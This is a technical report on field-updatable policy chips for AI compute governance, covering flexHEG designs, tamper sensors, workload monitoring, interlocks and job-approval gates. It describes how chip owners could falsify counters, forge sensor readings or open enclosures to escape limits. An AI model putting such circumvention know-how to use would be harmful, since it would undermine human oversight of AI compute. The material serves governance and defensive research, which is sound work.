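# Field-Updatable Response Policies in Tamper-Resistant AI Chips

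## What updatable policy chips are for and how far they have been built

An updatable policy chip is an AI chip (a processor for training and running AI models, also called an accelerator) with a protected component that measures the chip's work and checks it against a set of rules. The component acts when someone breaks a rule or tries to break into the component. The rules can change after the chip is sold, so a regulator could tighten a limit on chips already running in a data centre, much as a phone maker sends out a security patch. Researchers have worked on such designs mainly since 2024, hoping to enforce limits on the training of very large AI models, or to let developers prove that they kept to such limits without revealing trade secrets. As far as the published literature shows, nobody sells a chip that combines all of these features, though many of the parts exist.

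A chip's policy is the set of thresholds, decision logic and reactions in force on it at a given time. A field update changes the policy of a chip that its owner already has. The owner operates the chip and may want to escape the policy. The governor is the regulator, manufacturer or group of states with the right to approve the policy. Much of the difficulty arises because the chip is in the owner's possession rather than the governor's.

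### Why the chip is a point of control

Large training runs need thousands of specialised chips at once, and few firms make these chips. Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3 on 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips, as Petrie and Aarne (2025) note in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. Nvidia designs most of the AI chips in use, and the Taiwanese firm TSMC manufactures them. Fewer than two dozen plants worldwide made chips with features below 14 nanometres in 2023, according to a count cited in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026). A requirement on a handful of firms would therefore cover nearly every new AI chip.

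Ansari adds that processing power is easier to govern than data or algorithms because outsiders can detect it, sellers can withhold it, and anyone with access can count it. Datasets and finished models, by contrast, are files that are easy to copy. Processing power is measured in operations, usually written FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic step.

Controlling chips gives less control over AI development than this suggests. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 56 days on 2,048 chips, about an eighth as many as Meta used. Ansari also reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds, which weakens any rule that depends on finding one big cluster. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) accept in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that their design could probably govern only the most compute-intensive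 frontier of AI development.

Putting a rule on the chip is meant to address weaknesses in other ways of overseeing AI computing. Ansari finds that the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on figures that developers report about themselves, with no independent technical check. A cloud provider might do the checking within one country, but Petrie and Aarne point out that rival states may have nobody they would all trust with so close a view. Export controls act at the point of sale, and smugglers already move chips past them. In response to that gap, *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a US think tank, proposed attaching the rule to the chip so that it applies wherever the chip goes. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) makes a similar case, citing theft and diversion.

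### One reading, from detector to response

Suppose a company owns 100,000 chips, each doing 4×10^14 useful operations a second, under a policy that no training run may use more than 10^26 operations. The cluster as a whole does 4×10^19 operations a second, so it reaches the cap after

10^26 ÷ (4×10^19) = 2.5×10^6 seconds, or about 29 days.

A single chip would need about 7,900 years to reach the cap. One chip's work is not enough to show that a run has exceeded the cap, because each chip performs only 10^21 of the run's operations.

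A detector is a circuit or counter that measures the chip's work or its physical condition. Here it is a counter that goes up by 4×10^14 each second. The count then goes to a filter, the logic that determines whether readings call for a response. In the design of Petrie and colleagues, the filter runs on a guarantee processor, a small auditable processor beside the AI chip. This processor would attach a signed receipt to each intermediate result, recording how many operations went into it, and processors further along would add up the receipts. On day 29 the sum passes 10^26. The response is what the chip does next, which could range from a log entry to permanent shutdown. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) similarly distinguishes mechanisms that give a regulator visibility from mechanisms that enforce a rule. Under that distinction, a log entry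 provides visibility, while a halt enforces a rule.

If the governor then cuts the cap to 3×10^25, the cluster reaches it in under nine days. The update changes one number in the filter and leaves the counters and the response as they were. Being able to change a rule this easily makes field updates attractive but also dangerous. If an owner managed to install a cap of 10^28, all 100,000 chips would still enforce the cap, but it would no longer restrain anything.

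Other detectors detect tampering. A fine conductive mesh in the wall of the enclosure changes its electrical properties if someone drills through it. The filter has to distinguish drilling from a harmless disturbance, and the response might be to erase the chip's secret keys.

This report uses the labels detector, filter and response for convenience, to put the parts in order, but the proposals divide the system differently. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, a memo from August 2024, comes closest. It describes four layers: a secure processor that determines compliance, its inputs, tamper detection together with on-device enforcement, and a power source that works without mains supply.

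### Checking the code and guarding the box

The new cap would most likely arrive as firmware, the low-level code stored on a device to run its basic functions. Several existing techniques are relevant to whether the governor can rely on it.

A root of trust is the part of a device on which every later check depends. It is typically a secret key that the manufacturer fixes permanently into the silicon, together with the circuitry that uses it. Secure boot is a start-up check that lets only firmware with a valid signature run, so an owner cannot write a more generous policy and load it. Rollback protection stops the owner from reinstalling the old firmware with the 10^26 cap, which also carries a valid signature and which the owner may well have kept. The device uses a version number in secure memory to reject it. Attestation is a signed statement from a chip about its identity and the code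 it runs. The governor could use it to learn which of the 100,000 chips had taken the new cap without visiting any of them.

All of this assumes that nobody has opened the hardware. Engineers describe physical protection in terms that sound alike and do different jobs:

- Tamper-resistant hardware makes interference slow, expensive or likely to fail.
- Tamper-evident hardware leaves a mark that an inspector can find afterwards. Seals and cameras work this way, and they need neither a battery nor a self-destruct mechanism.
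- Tamper-responsive hardware senses the attempt and acts at once, by wiping keys or disabling the chip. It needs sensors that keep working when someone pulls the plug.

One enclosure can combine them. "Tamper-proof", a word that turns up in many of the proposals, is best read as an aspiration.

### Three kinds of setting

How much protection is enough depends on what the owner is prepared to do. CNAS distinguishes minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings.

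In a minimally adversarial setting, the owner presumably has little wish to cheat, and the concerns are mistakes and out-of-date software. Security features already on commercial chips may be enough for this setting. Ansari, for instance, would use existing performance counters for near-term domestic regulation where data centre operators cooperate, but rates them the weakest option against anyone hostile.

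A covert adversary cheats only if the cheating can stay hidden. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, uses Aumann and Lindell's definition from cryptography, under which cheating is not worthwhile when the likelihood of detection multiplied by the loss from getting caught exceeds the expected gain. Petrie and Aarne put AI companies under domestic regulation in this class. They cite Volkswagen as a precedent, where dozens of employees helped modify cars so that they wrongly passed emissions tests. A state inside a verification treaty is also a covert adversary, with perhaps hundreds of specialists and possibly a role in designing the chip.

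Tamper evidence and random inspection make it hard to open many enclosures unnoticed. Say the company in the example secretly opens 1,000 of its 100,000 enclosures, and inspectors examine 300 chips at random. If they recognise every broken seal, the chance that they miss all the opened chips is about 0.99^300, or 5%. But they may not recognise every one, since Petrie and Aarne note that people have apparently defeated some Cold War seals. An owner can also report a few chips as lost to hide tampering.

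An openly adversarial owner has no need to hide tampering. A state that leaves a treaty could put thousands of experts to work on the chips it already holds, and the governor would learn nothing new from a broken seal. The hardware therefore has to disable itself before the attacker reaches the policy. Petrie and Aarne think that states can probably compromise the best enclosures now available, and they find the cost per device hard to estimate. That cost matters a great deal when there are many devices to open. A workshop that opened 100 enclosures a day would need 1,000 days to free the whole cluster in the example, although a firmware flaw might let an attacker free all of it in an afternoon.

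Ansari argues that governance hardware should aim for tamper evidence, on the model of nuclear inspections, rather than wait for absolute protection. That seems right for verification. But tamper evidence would not restrain an owner in the open setting, and a cap meant to bind a state after it has left the agreement would require much more.

### From the 2024 reports to the flexHEG series

The example design in CNAS's January 2024 report puts a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module would block the chip unless the chip had valid, up-to-date firmware and, where the rules required one, a current licence (a signed, expiring permission). A working paper published the same month by RAND, an American research institute, described a milder version. According to Ansari, a chip in that version falls to 1% of its normal performance when its licence runs out.

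The memo of August 2024 went further and set two requirements. First, there must be no practical way to bypass the check and keep the chip usable, even with sophisticated physical tampering. Second, decision-makers must have "maximum flexibility" without new hardware. These requirements are in tension because the device has to resist changes by the person holding it but accept changes from someone far away.

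In *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, an interim report of the same month, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) argued for the flexibility anyway, because nobody can predict well which rules a fast-moving technology will need, and fixed rules pile up after they stop being useful. The EU, for example, sets the threshold for its stricter duties on general-purpose models at 10^25 operations, but the compute behind frontier models has, by Ansari's figures, doubled about every six months. At that rate, a threshold set at the frontier is a sixteenth of frontier compute two years later. Unlike a threshold in a statute, which lawmakers can amend, one etched into silicon stays until the chip wears out. CNAS gives a second reason, unrelated to changing the rules: owners should have to install the repair when somebody finds a security flaw.

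If a chip stops working unless it receives new firmware every three months, its owner must accept whatever the next version contains. The interim report identifies this risk. It suggests requiring signatures from several parties and letting any chip fall back permanently to a minimal set of rules, such as a limit on cluster size.

In April 2025 the same group began a three-part series on the general idea, the engineering and the international politics, commissioned by ARIA, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. By then they had retreated from an important part of the original vision of David "davidad" Dalrymple, who conceived flexHEG. In that vision, the rules on the chip would also restrict all future rules, so that no later update could, say, make chips report on their owners. Petrie and colleagues judged this most likely infeasible, at least in early versions,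 because it would require a formal language that defined terms like "backdoor" and "phoning home" exactly, and a bottom layer of firmware that nobody could ever correct. They also doubted that those with the power to set rules would agree to limit that power. To keep to the spirit of the original, they suggested using the chips for verification, perhaps with commitments that owners take on voluntarily, and having no mechanism for forced updates at all.

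The same report nevertheless lists compulsory updates as an option. A guarantee processor could block its chip unless it received new firmware at set intervals. If the interval were programmable, the governor could tighten or loosen the requirement as the situation changed.

### What exists, and how long the rest would take

CNAS wrote in 2024 that chips already on the market had much of the needed functionality. iPhones block unauthorised applications with on-chip checks, and Google uses similar mechanisms to verify remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. Nvidia's H100 has more of this functionality than most chips, with secure boot, attestation, keys fused in at manufacture, and counters for operations, memory accesses and power. But Nvidia built the counters for debugging, and they are accessible through firmware interfaces. The chip's confidential-computing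 mode, which shields code and data from the machine's operator, covered only a single server in the early release that Petrie and Aarne examined in April 2025.

Strong enclosures also exist for much smaller hardware. Petrie and Aarne found four devices on sale, from IBM and a firm called Private Machines, with the top rating under FIPS 140, the US standard for cryptographic hardware. Nobody has publicly broken any of the four, although an older IBM model was broken. But an AI chip gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, which has to escape through the same enclosure that keeps attackers out.

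Ansari's April 2026 taxonomy rates 20 mechanisms for governing AI hardware on a four-step scale. "Currently deployable" means production systems or functional prototypes exist, "near-term" means only engineering remains, "requires R&D" means the idea is plausible but lacks a working prototype, and "speculative" means nobody has a clear way to build it. The taxonomy rates the mechanisms closest to an updatable policy chip as follows.

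| Mechanism | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|
| Physical inspection of data centres | Currently deployable |
| Remote attestation with expiring licences | Near-term on existing commercial features; requires R&D to withstand states with physical access |
| Counting operations on the chip | Requires R&D |
| Verifiable claims from a flexHEG guarantee processor | Requires R&D |
| Off-switches embedded in the chip | Requires R&D |
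| Remote slowing or disabling | Requires R&D technically; speculative politically |
| Training runs that need several parties' signatures | Speculative |

Ansari based the ratings on a review of published work, taking the more cautious view where sources disagreed, and tested no hardware. The ratings may be slightly harsh on flexHEG, which has at least one prototype, a device that measures a chip's power draw from outside. Still, the 2024 memo expressed hope for compelling prototypes of the full design by the end of 2025, and nothing in the taxonomy suggests that anyone delivered them. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* argues more generally that the technical tools needed to carry out governance proposals are often missing.

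Even a finished design would take years to have much effect, because old chips stay useful. Petrie and Aarne start from an analysis by the research institute Epoch AI, which implies that a generation of chips drops out of frontier work 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor's launch. They add a rough 1 to 4 years for getting the changes into every leading design, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day a manufacturer starts serious work. If one had started in the month they published, the new chips would have displaced the old between the end of 2028 and early 2033, well after Petrie and Aarne's goal of deployment in 2027. CNAS estimates 18 months to 4 years for research, and Ansari quotes the same team as estimating a further 4 years for wide deployment, which gives 5.5 to 8 years in total.

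A firmware update to chips already in use, or an extra component fitted to them, could come sooner. Petrie and Aarne think this could take 2 to 4 years if integration proves straightforward. Firmware would have to rely on whatever physical protection the chips already have, and an added component may be easier for an attacker to detach than one built into the chip.

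## What the chip can measure

Detectors that monitor the chip's physical condition can't replace detectors that monitor its workload, or vice versa. An owner could carry out a forbidden run on a chip whose enclosure is still sealed, and a low operation count is unreliable if someone has rewired the counter.

Makers of cryptographic hardware have used the physical detectors for decades. Most of the workload detectors are still proposals, although chips on the market already produce much of the raw data they would use.

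### Voltage, clock and temperature

A digital circuit produces correct results only within a certain range of voltage, clock speed and temperature. An attacker who briefly pushes it out of that range may cause an error they can exploit, such as making secure boot accept unsigned firmware. Detectors for these quantities compare each reading with its normal range. Petrie and Aarne suggest adding sensors for lasers, radiation and the rate of temperature change.

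One cheap detector is the ring oscillator, a loop containing an odd number of inverters (circuits that turn a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1). Because the number is odd, the loop never settles, and its signal keeps flipping at a frequency of

f = 1 ÷ (2 × n × t),

where n is the number of inverters and t is the delay through each one. When the supply voltage falls, the inverters slow down and the frequency drops. A counter tallies the oscillations over a fixed interval, so a faster reading is also a coarser one. At 100 MHz, a count over 10 microseconds reaches 1,000 and can register a change of 0.1%. A count over one microsecond can register only a change of 1%.

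A sensor that only guards the chip while it is running can run on the chip's own power supply, but it needs a battery if it also has to protect stored keys while the chip is switched off.

### One oscillator for three jobs

Yao, Kiaei and colleagues (2021), in *Programmable Ring Oscillator (PRO)*, built an oscillator whose frequency the defender can change while the chip is running. They divided the loop into six cells, each with a switch that sends the signal either through the cell's inverters or past them. Two cells had 4 inverters, two had 8 and two had 16, and one more inverter was always in the loop. The loop could therefore contain from 1 to 57 inverters, in steps of four. The six switches have 64 settings but give only 15 different lengths, so many settings produce loops of equal length. Comparing these loops shows how much the chip's parts vary from manufacture, which helps in deciding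 how large a deviation is suspicious.

The test chip was a Xilinx Spartan-6, a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), whose circuitry is configured after manufacture. The oscillator's frequency on this chip ranged from 22 to 123.44 MHz. An array of 36 oscillators, in nine rows of four, spanned the whole chip and used 4.1% of its logic.

For power monitoring, the researchers gradually lowered the chip's supply voltage from 1.33 volts, and the frequency fell steadily. The fall was steepest at the highest frequencies, so a faster setting makes the sensor more sensitive.

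To test fault detection, researchers ran the standard encryption algorithm AES next to 524 circuits whose only function was to waste enough power to make the encryption produce wrong results. In each of three placements of these circuits, the array identified the correct row and half of the chip, though by a thin margin. In the first placement, the average frequency drop ratio was 0.2184 on the affected side and 0.213 on the other. The researchers also fired electromagnetic pulses from a probe about 1.5 mm above the chip. Some oscillators shifted in frequency and others returned absurd readings of around 4×10^7 MHz, and both effects made the pulses detectable.

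The third job is hiding side-channel leakage, information that escapes through physical effects such as power draw. Someone who records a chip's power draw while it encrypts data may be able to work out the secret key. In the experiment, a single oscillator drove one of the chip's output pins and changed frequency at random every 2 milliseconds during a 41-millisecond encryption. The random changes are much harder for an attacker to filter out than a steady tone. Across 50,000 recordings, a standard statistical test found far less leakage with the oscillator on.

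There is limited evidence that this design would work on AI chips. The encryption circuit ran at 24 MHz on a small FPGA, whereas an AI chip can draw over a kilowatt, and its load presumably varies enough to hide a small disturbance. Yao and colleagues tested hiding and fault detection in separate set-ups, so it is unclear how well one array would do both at once. They also assumed that the attacker would not attack the sensors, which is unsafe to assume for a governance chip because its owner has good reason to attack them first. In *NonSense*, Cetin, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2026) concluded that the anti-tamper sensors on FPGAs are themselves a weak point, and that designers should not assume they are reliable, either under attack or as the chip ages.

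### Meshes and radio waves

Other detectors monitor the enclosure. The most established is a conductive mesh, a fine metal track in the enclosure's walls. A circuit continuously measures the track's resistance or capacitance. Active sensing of this kind can respond in about a millisecond, according to Petrie and Aarne. IBM's 4767 cryptographic card, which has the top FIPS 140 rating, combines a mesh with voltage and temperature sensors.

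The mesh needs constant power. If the battery runs out in a warehouse, someone could open and close the enclosure without the mesh registering it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* therefore suggests keeping the mesh powered even during shipping, much as refrigerated goods are kept cold in transit.

Meshes are also awkward to manufacture and hard to stretch around a whole server. Staat, Tobisch and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Tamper Radio*, tried radio waves instead. One antenna inside a metal case transmits, another receives, and the waves bounce off everything in between. The received signal therefore acts as a fingerprint of the case's contents. The system records a reference in a trusted setting and compares later readings with it. At each frequency, the difference between the reference strength a and the new strength b is

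d = 1 − 2ab ÷ (a² + b²).

The value of d is 0 if nothing has changed and approaches 1 as the two strengths move apart. If the signal doubles at one frequency, d is 0.2 there. The system averages d over its 500 frequencies, which lie between 2 and 9 GHz, and raises an alarm if the average is too high.

The researchers used a robot to push needles through holes in the lid. In an empty aluminium box, the system could detect a needle 0.1 mm thick once it was 16 mm inside. They then tested the system in a working Dell server, with fans running and the processor load alternating between 0% and 100% about every three hours. Over ten days, the system distinguished most insertions of a 1 mm needle, 40 mm deep, from normal operation. Ignoring the 30% of frequencies that had fluctuated most during a training period improved detection substantially. Even then, the tampered and untampered readings overlapped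 at a few moments, when an insertion could have gone unnoticed.

The antennas also covered the server unevenly, and the ten-day test used only the part they covered well, which had 117 of the 170 usable holes. Waves are weak close to a metal wall, so the underside of the main circuit board would probably have been unprotected, and protecting it would have required redesigning the server.

Radio measurement is slower than a mesh. One reading took about 250 milliseconds with laboratory equipment, or 700 milliseconds with commercial transceivers that cost less than $5. The prototype averaged ten readings for each measurement, so a full measurement takes 2.5 to 7 seconds. The radio system also needs a battery, and Staat and colleagues would treat any loss of power as a sign of tampering.

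*Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues, 2025) addresses some of the remaining problems with the 2021 system. That system used 7 GHz of radio spectrum, which may break spectrum rules, and its designers assumed that no attacker could predict the signal. A determined attacker might build a copy of the case, learn what signal the receiver should get and feed it a false one.

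Their remedy was a panel of 64 small reflectors inside a desktop computer, each with two settings. Changing the settings changes the fingerprint, so an attacker with a perfect copy of the case still wouldn't know which fingerprint to imitate. The panel also helps detection when the band is narrow. With the full 7 GHz, the system detected a 0.3 mm needle at all 250 test positions, with the alarm level set just high enough to avoid false alarms in the same data. With only 20 MHz and the panel fixed, it missed 77.2% of the insertions. Fifty random panel settings gave miss rates of between 36% and 70% at the same frequency. The researchers found they could choose a good setting without knowing anything about the attack, by looking for one that made the received signal as weak as possible.

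Radio may suit AI servers better than a mesh in one respect, because cooling air has to pass through the enclosure. Petrie and Aarne suggest letting the air through a metal-coated foam that blocks any straight path for a tool, and using radio to sense the foam's exact shape. Nobody appears to have built this.

### Keys that come from the enclosure

A physically unclonable function (PUF) avoids the need for a constant battery by deriving a secret key from tiny, random differences that manufacturing leaves in an object. *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (2022) describes enclosures that use the mesh as this object. The device measures differences in capacitance across the mesh and turns them into a key that decrypts its other secrets. Drilling through the wall changes the capacitance, so the device can no longer derive the key or decrypt its secrets. This works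 even if the drilling happened with the power off, because the key does not exist until the device measures the mesh again.

Many chips already have PUFs based on their memory cells. These PUFs identify the chip but don't protect anything around it, so they can't replace a PUF in the enclosure.

The main difficulty is that heat and humidity also change the capacitance. Error-correcting codes can recover the same key despite small changes, but the more change they tolerate, the more damage an attacker can do without destroying the key.

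Petrie and Aarne estimate that deriving the key may also take seconds. That is fast enough at start-up but too slow to stop someone who attacks a running chip, when the key is already in use. *Information Theoretic Analysis of PUF-Based Tamper Protection* (2025) notes that such devices therefore include a faster detector for when they are running. A chip built this way would not need a battery, because the key protects it while it is off and active sensing on mains power protects it while it is on. This assumes that cutting the power also wipes the key from working memory.

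### Five views of the chip's work

None of these sensors reveals what the chip is computing. Petrie and Aarne list five sources of data that could. The table lists what each could show a governor and how an owner might respond.

| Source | What it reveals about training | What it misses | How an owner could falsify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory contents | The model's structure and its current state | Work done between two snapshots | Feed false data to a reader outside the chip |
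| Instructions | The programs sent to the chip | Whether the chip ran them as sent | Alter the chip so that it does something else |
| Network traffic | Which chips work together and what they exchange | Work that stays inside one chip | Send data by a route that avoids the monitor |
| Performance counters | Amounts of arithmetic, memory use and communication | What the work was for | Tamper with the firmware that reports the counts |
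| Power draw | When the chips work hard, and roughly how hard | Whether the work is AI training | Modify the hardware, or run extra work to disguise the pattern |

Reading the chip's memory reveals the most, because it holds the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). But an add-on monitor could only sample the memory traffic. An H100 moves about 3,000 GB a second to and from its memory, while the PCIe connection that a plug-in monitor would use carries 128 GB a second, about 4% as much. A sophisticated owner might also forge the monitor's readings, which pass through several other components. Petrie and Aarne found in 2025 that Nvidia's confidential-computing mode stops third-party devices from reading the memory at all.

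The instructions a chip carries out are a more compact record. AI work consists largely of multiplying numbers and adding the results, so the share of these steps among all instructions helps identify it, as Ansari reports from a RAND analysis. But the record is only as trustworthy as the chip itself.

Performance counters reduce the work to a few totals. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* matches each total to a kind of activity. Heavy use of the floating-point units suggests high-accuracy matrix multiplication, and heavy traffic between chips suggests that many of them are training or running one model together. The simplest total is a count of clock cycles, which is relatively easy to make and hard to tamper with, but it measures how long the chip ran rather than how much useful work it did. Suppose that each chip in the 100,000-chip cluster could do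 at most 10^15 operations a second but achieves the usual 4×10^14. If the policy converted cycles into operations at the maximum rate, the cluster would appear to reach the cap of 10^26 after 11.6 days instead of 29. A governor could correct for this by assuming a lower rate, but then an owner who ran the chips more efficiently could train past the cap before the count reached it.

Purpose-built meters could replace the debugging counters on current chips without taking up much space. The design in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* has not been built, but according to Ansari, each of its metering blocks needs fewer than 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would therefore need fewer than 400 million transistors, less than 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100.

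Power draw is hard to fake, but it doesn't reveal what the chips are computing. A cluster of 100,000 chips at 1,200 watts each draws 120 megawatts before cooling, which is hard to hide from the electricity company. Even the much smaller training run for the language model BLOOM used about 3,600 kWh a day, or a steady 150 kilowatts. But climate simulations and financial models also draw a lot of power for long periods. Ansari found no published figure for how often power monitoring would misclassify such work as AI training.

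Combining data sources makes AI training easier to identify. Ansari cites classifiers that used power, network, memory and processor data together to identify training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. That result comes from cooperative settings, and no one has systematically tested what happens when an owner disguises training as other work. Accuracy falls when a training run is split between cloud providers.

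Petrie and Aarne also point out that an owner would have to falsify every independent source to escape notice. Counts of operations, memory accesses and network traffic aren't independent if they all pass through the same firmware, because they could all be wrong together. An outside power meter is useful mainly because it doesn't depend on that firmware, which may be why the existing flexHEG prototype measures power.

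### The interlock

Petrie and Aarne address the falsification problem by putting the detector where the owner can't bypass it. An interlock is a component through which all data entering or leaving the AI chip must pass. It sits inside the secure enclosure with the chip, and the guarantee processor controls it. No one has built one for this purpose, but Amazon's Nitro system uses network cards in a similar way, as a hardware barrier between its customers' virtual machines.

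The proposed procedure for a job that uses many chips runs as follows:

1. The owner declares which chips will send data to which others, giving each chip's identity number.
2. The guarantee processor on each chip works out from this declaration where its own chip will send data.
3. It obtains those chips' public keys, which let it encrypt a message that only the intended chip can read. The keys come either from a table on the device or from an outside body, which could refuse the connection or limit it.
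4. It generates a random session key and loads it into the encryption engine on its chip's outgoing path.
5. It encrypts a copy of the session key for each approved recipient and sends it.
6. Each recipient decrypts the session key, checks the sender's approval if the policy requires that, and loads the key into the engine on its incoming path.
7. The job starts. The interlocks encrypt data as it leaves one chip and decrypt it as it enters another, and the guarantee processors can read it on the way through.

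The owner can still plug in any cable, but a chip outside the approved group would receive only scrambled data.

The governor can treat the AI chip as a black box, with no need for anyone to know how the chip works or trust its internal counters, because all instructions, data and results pass through the interlock. A chip with secretly altered circuits could do some unrecorded work, but it could not pass the results to other chips without sending them through the interlock. Working alone, a single chip in the example would take about 7,900 years to reach the cap. Chip designers would not have to reveal trade secrets, and engineers could adapt the same interlock to a new chip fairly quickly.

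The interlock does not directly show how many operations took place between input and output. The guarantee processor would have to infer the number from the data or check it by repeating some of the work. Nvidia's Blackwell chip has 192 main computing blocks, so continuously rechecking one of them would require a guarantee processor with about 1/192 of the chip's computing power. Totaling operations across many chips is a further problem.

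The interlock's location also matters. Petrie and Aarne consider putting it in the AI chip, beside the chip or in the memory, or making it a separate relay. Their most practical suggestion is to replace or reprogram the network card, which data centres can already buy from different manufacturers. Modern cards handle up to 100 GB a second and often include encryption hardware. However, chips in the same server or rack also exchange data over NVLink, Nvidia's direct connection, which bypasses the network card. An interlock on the card would therefore have to treat the whole group of chips as one black box, and the enclosure would have to surround them all.

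The key scheme has a weakness because each chip uses one session key for all its recipients, which saves effort when it sends the same data to many of them. An attacker who broke into one enclosure could therefore read everything that chip's senders were transmitting and forge messages from them. Petrie and Aarne suggest that senders occasionally sign a summary of what they have sent, using a private key that never leaves the device. That would limit forgery, but the attacker could still read the traffic.

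### What encryption would cost

Petrie and Aarne estimate the cost of encrypting all this traffic on an H100. The encryption method, AES with a 256-bit key, puts the data through 14 rounds of about four operations each, which they round to 50 operations per byte. Checking that nobody has altered the data takes about half as much again, for a total of 75. An H100 can do 1.98×10^15 simple 8-bit operations a second, so the share of its computing power that encryption would need is

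bandwidth in bytes per second × 75 ÷ (1.98×10^15).

For NVLink, at 900 GB a second, this gives 6.75×10^13 ÷ (1.98×10^15), or about 3%. The other connections follow in the same way.

| Traffic to encrypt | Bandwidth | Share of computing power | Equivalent in a cluster of 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCIe, towards the wider network | 128 GB/s | about 0.5% | about 500 chips |
| NVLink, between neighbouring chips | 900 GB/s | about 3% | about 3,000 chips |
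| Memory | 3,000 GB/s | about 11% | about 11,000 chips |

(The PCIe line in Petrie and Aarne's calculation shows the memory bandwidth by mistake. Their result of 0.5% is correct for the 128 GB a second that they give elsewhere.)

These order-of-magnitude figures assume that an encryption step takes as much computation as a simple arithmetic operation, and dedicated circuits could well be more efficient. Petrie and Aarne also roughly guess how much extra cost AI developers would accept: 1–2% in typical circumstances, 5% if regulations required it, and 20% with strong high-level support. If the shares of computing power translate roughly into cost, encrypting PCIe traffic would be acceptable almost anywhere, NVLink would probably take a legal requirement, and memory would need something like a treaty. An interlock that lacked the capacity to check everything could verify randomly chosen pieces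 of the traffic with a small fraction of the computation.

Delay may be harder to deal with than computing power, because chips that train a model together spend much of their time waiting for each other's results. AES helps because the hardware can prepare the scrambling pattern before the data arrives and then combine the two almost instantly, but the H100's existing encryption of PCIe traffic still adds a noticeable delay. To save time, some network switches add up results as they pass through, which they can't do with encrypted data unless they also have guarantee processors and enclosures. Ansari says that how much passing all of a chip's traffic through a guarantee processor would reduce performance is an open engineering question that the published literature has not yet addressed.

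## How a chip could judge a training run

A count of 10^21 operations on one chip could come from a forbidden training run, a permitted one or a chatbot answering customers, so the governor needs a way to distinguish them. Petrie and Aarne describe four approaches, which differ in what the owner must reveal and in how they fail.

| Approach | Input | Output | Cost in privacy | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
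| Logs for later audit | Memory snapshots, code and training data | An auditor's judgement after the fact | High: the auditor may see the model and the methods behind it | Auditors miss a run built to look innocent |
| Automatic classification | Power draw, memory use, communication patterns, perhaps the programs | A label such as "training", or a probability | Low if the classifier runs on the chip | False alarms and missed runs |
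| Declared compute graph | The developer's statement of each operation and data transfer | Confirmation that the work matches the statement and the policy | Low if the checks run on the chip | Undeclared work goes unnoticed, or a badly timed check misses a change |
| Restricted software framework | Requests made through a limited set of commands | Permission or refusal | Low to moderate: the developer may have to state the model's size and design | The framework blocks legitimate work, or a flaw in it lets forbidden work through |

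### Logs and declared steps

The chip would take snapshots of its memory at random moments and store a hash of each one in secure hardware for a later audit. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if the file changes. At the audit, the developer would hand over the full snapshots, which would have to match the hashes, along with the code and data that lead from each snapshot to the next.

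This needs little new technology, but it takes a lot of time from skilled engineers, especially if every developer builds models differently. Petrie and Aarne suggest two ways to limit the loss of secrecy. The owner could keep the logs and open them only after an incident, as with an aircraft's flight recorder. Or regulators could receive the logs after a delay, when the secrets in them matter less.

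A declared compute graph would replace most of the auditor's work with automatic checks. The graph lists a job's operations in order, with the data that each one uses and produces. If the model goes through the same steps every time, the developer could declare the whole graph in advance, and the guarantee processor could compare it with the policy before the job starts. A mixture-of-experts model sends each piece of data through different parts of the network depending on its content, so the developer would instead declare each operation as it happens.

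The guarantee processor then checks the declaration by repeating a random portion of the work. A kernel is a small program that the chip applies to a large block of numbers, and Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that a chip runs 10 kernels a second. If the guarantee processor can repeat one kernel in 192, it checks about 188 an hour. An owner who falsifies 1% of the results would then have a 0.99^188, or about 15%, chance of going undetected for an hour, and a negligible chance of going undetected for a whole day.

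Repeating a chip's declared work doesn't show that the chip did nothing else. To guard against undeclared work, the governor would have to rely on the interlock, which stops undeclared results from reaching other chips. The guarantee processor also can't easily repeat a calculation whose result depends on hidden state inside the chip.

At about 1 kilobyte per kernel, 100,000 chips produce 1 GB of declarations a second, or about 2.5 million GB over the 29 days the example cluster needs to reach its cap. No single guarantee processor could store that, so the processors would have to share the checking or condense the record as they go. Petrie and Aarne still think the declaration approach is the most valuable one to research. They estimate that developing a language to describe the work and a system to check it would take about 20 person-years, and that tools to translate existing kernels would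 take another four.

### Approving a job before it starts

A restricted framework avoids some of this checking by limiting what developers can ask the chip to do. It might have no command for a loop whose length depends on the data, or require developers to enter the model's size before training. This makes forbidden work hard to express and causes few false alarms. But developers would have to change how they work, and a framework adapted from an existing tool such as PyTorch could inherit security flaws from code that was not designed to be secure.

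In *WADJET*, El-Hadedy (2026) built and tested a hardware gate that starts a job only if a separate authority has approved it. The gate was meant to protect small embedded devices from faulty or hijacked software, not to govern AI, but it is relevant here because its design treats the accelerator's own operating software as untrustworthy.

Normally, a processor starts an accelerator by writing values into its registers one at a time. The values give the locations of the input, the weights and the output, and the sizes of the matrices. A final write starts the job, and the accelerator runs whatever the registers contain. With the gate in place, the procedure is different:

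1. The authority, on a separate board, prepares all 12 register writes for a job. It encrypts them with a key that the untrusted software doesn't have, and attaches a sequence number and a check value.
2. The software passes this sealed job to the gate.
3. The gate decrypts the job into a holding area and uses the check value to confirm that nobody has altered it.
4. The gate confirms that the sequence number is higher than any it has accepted before, and records it so that the same approval can't work twice.
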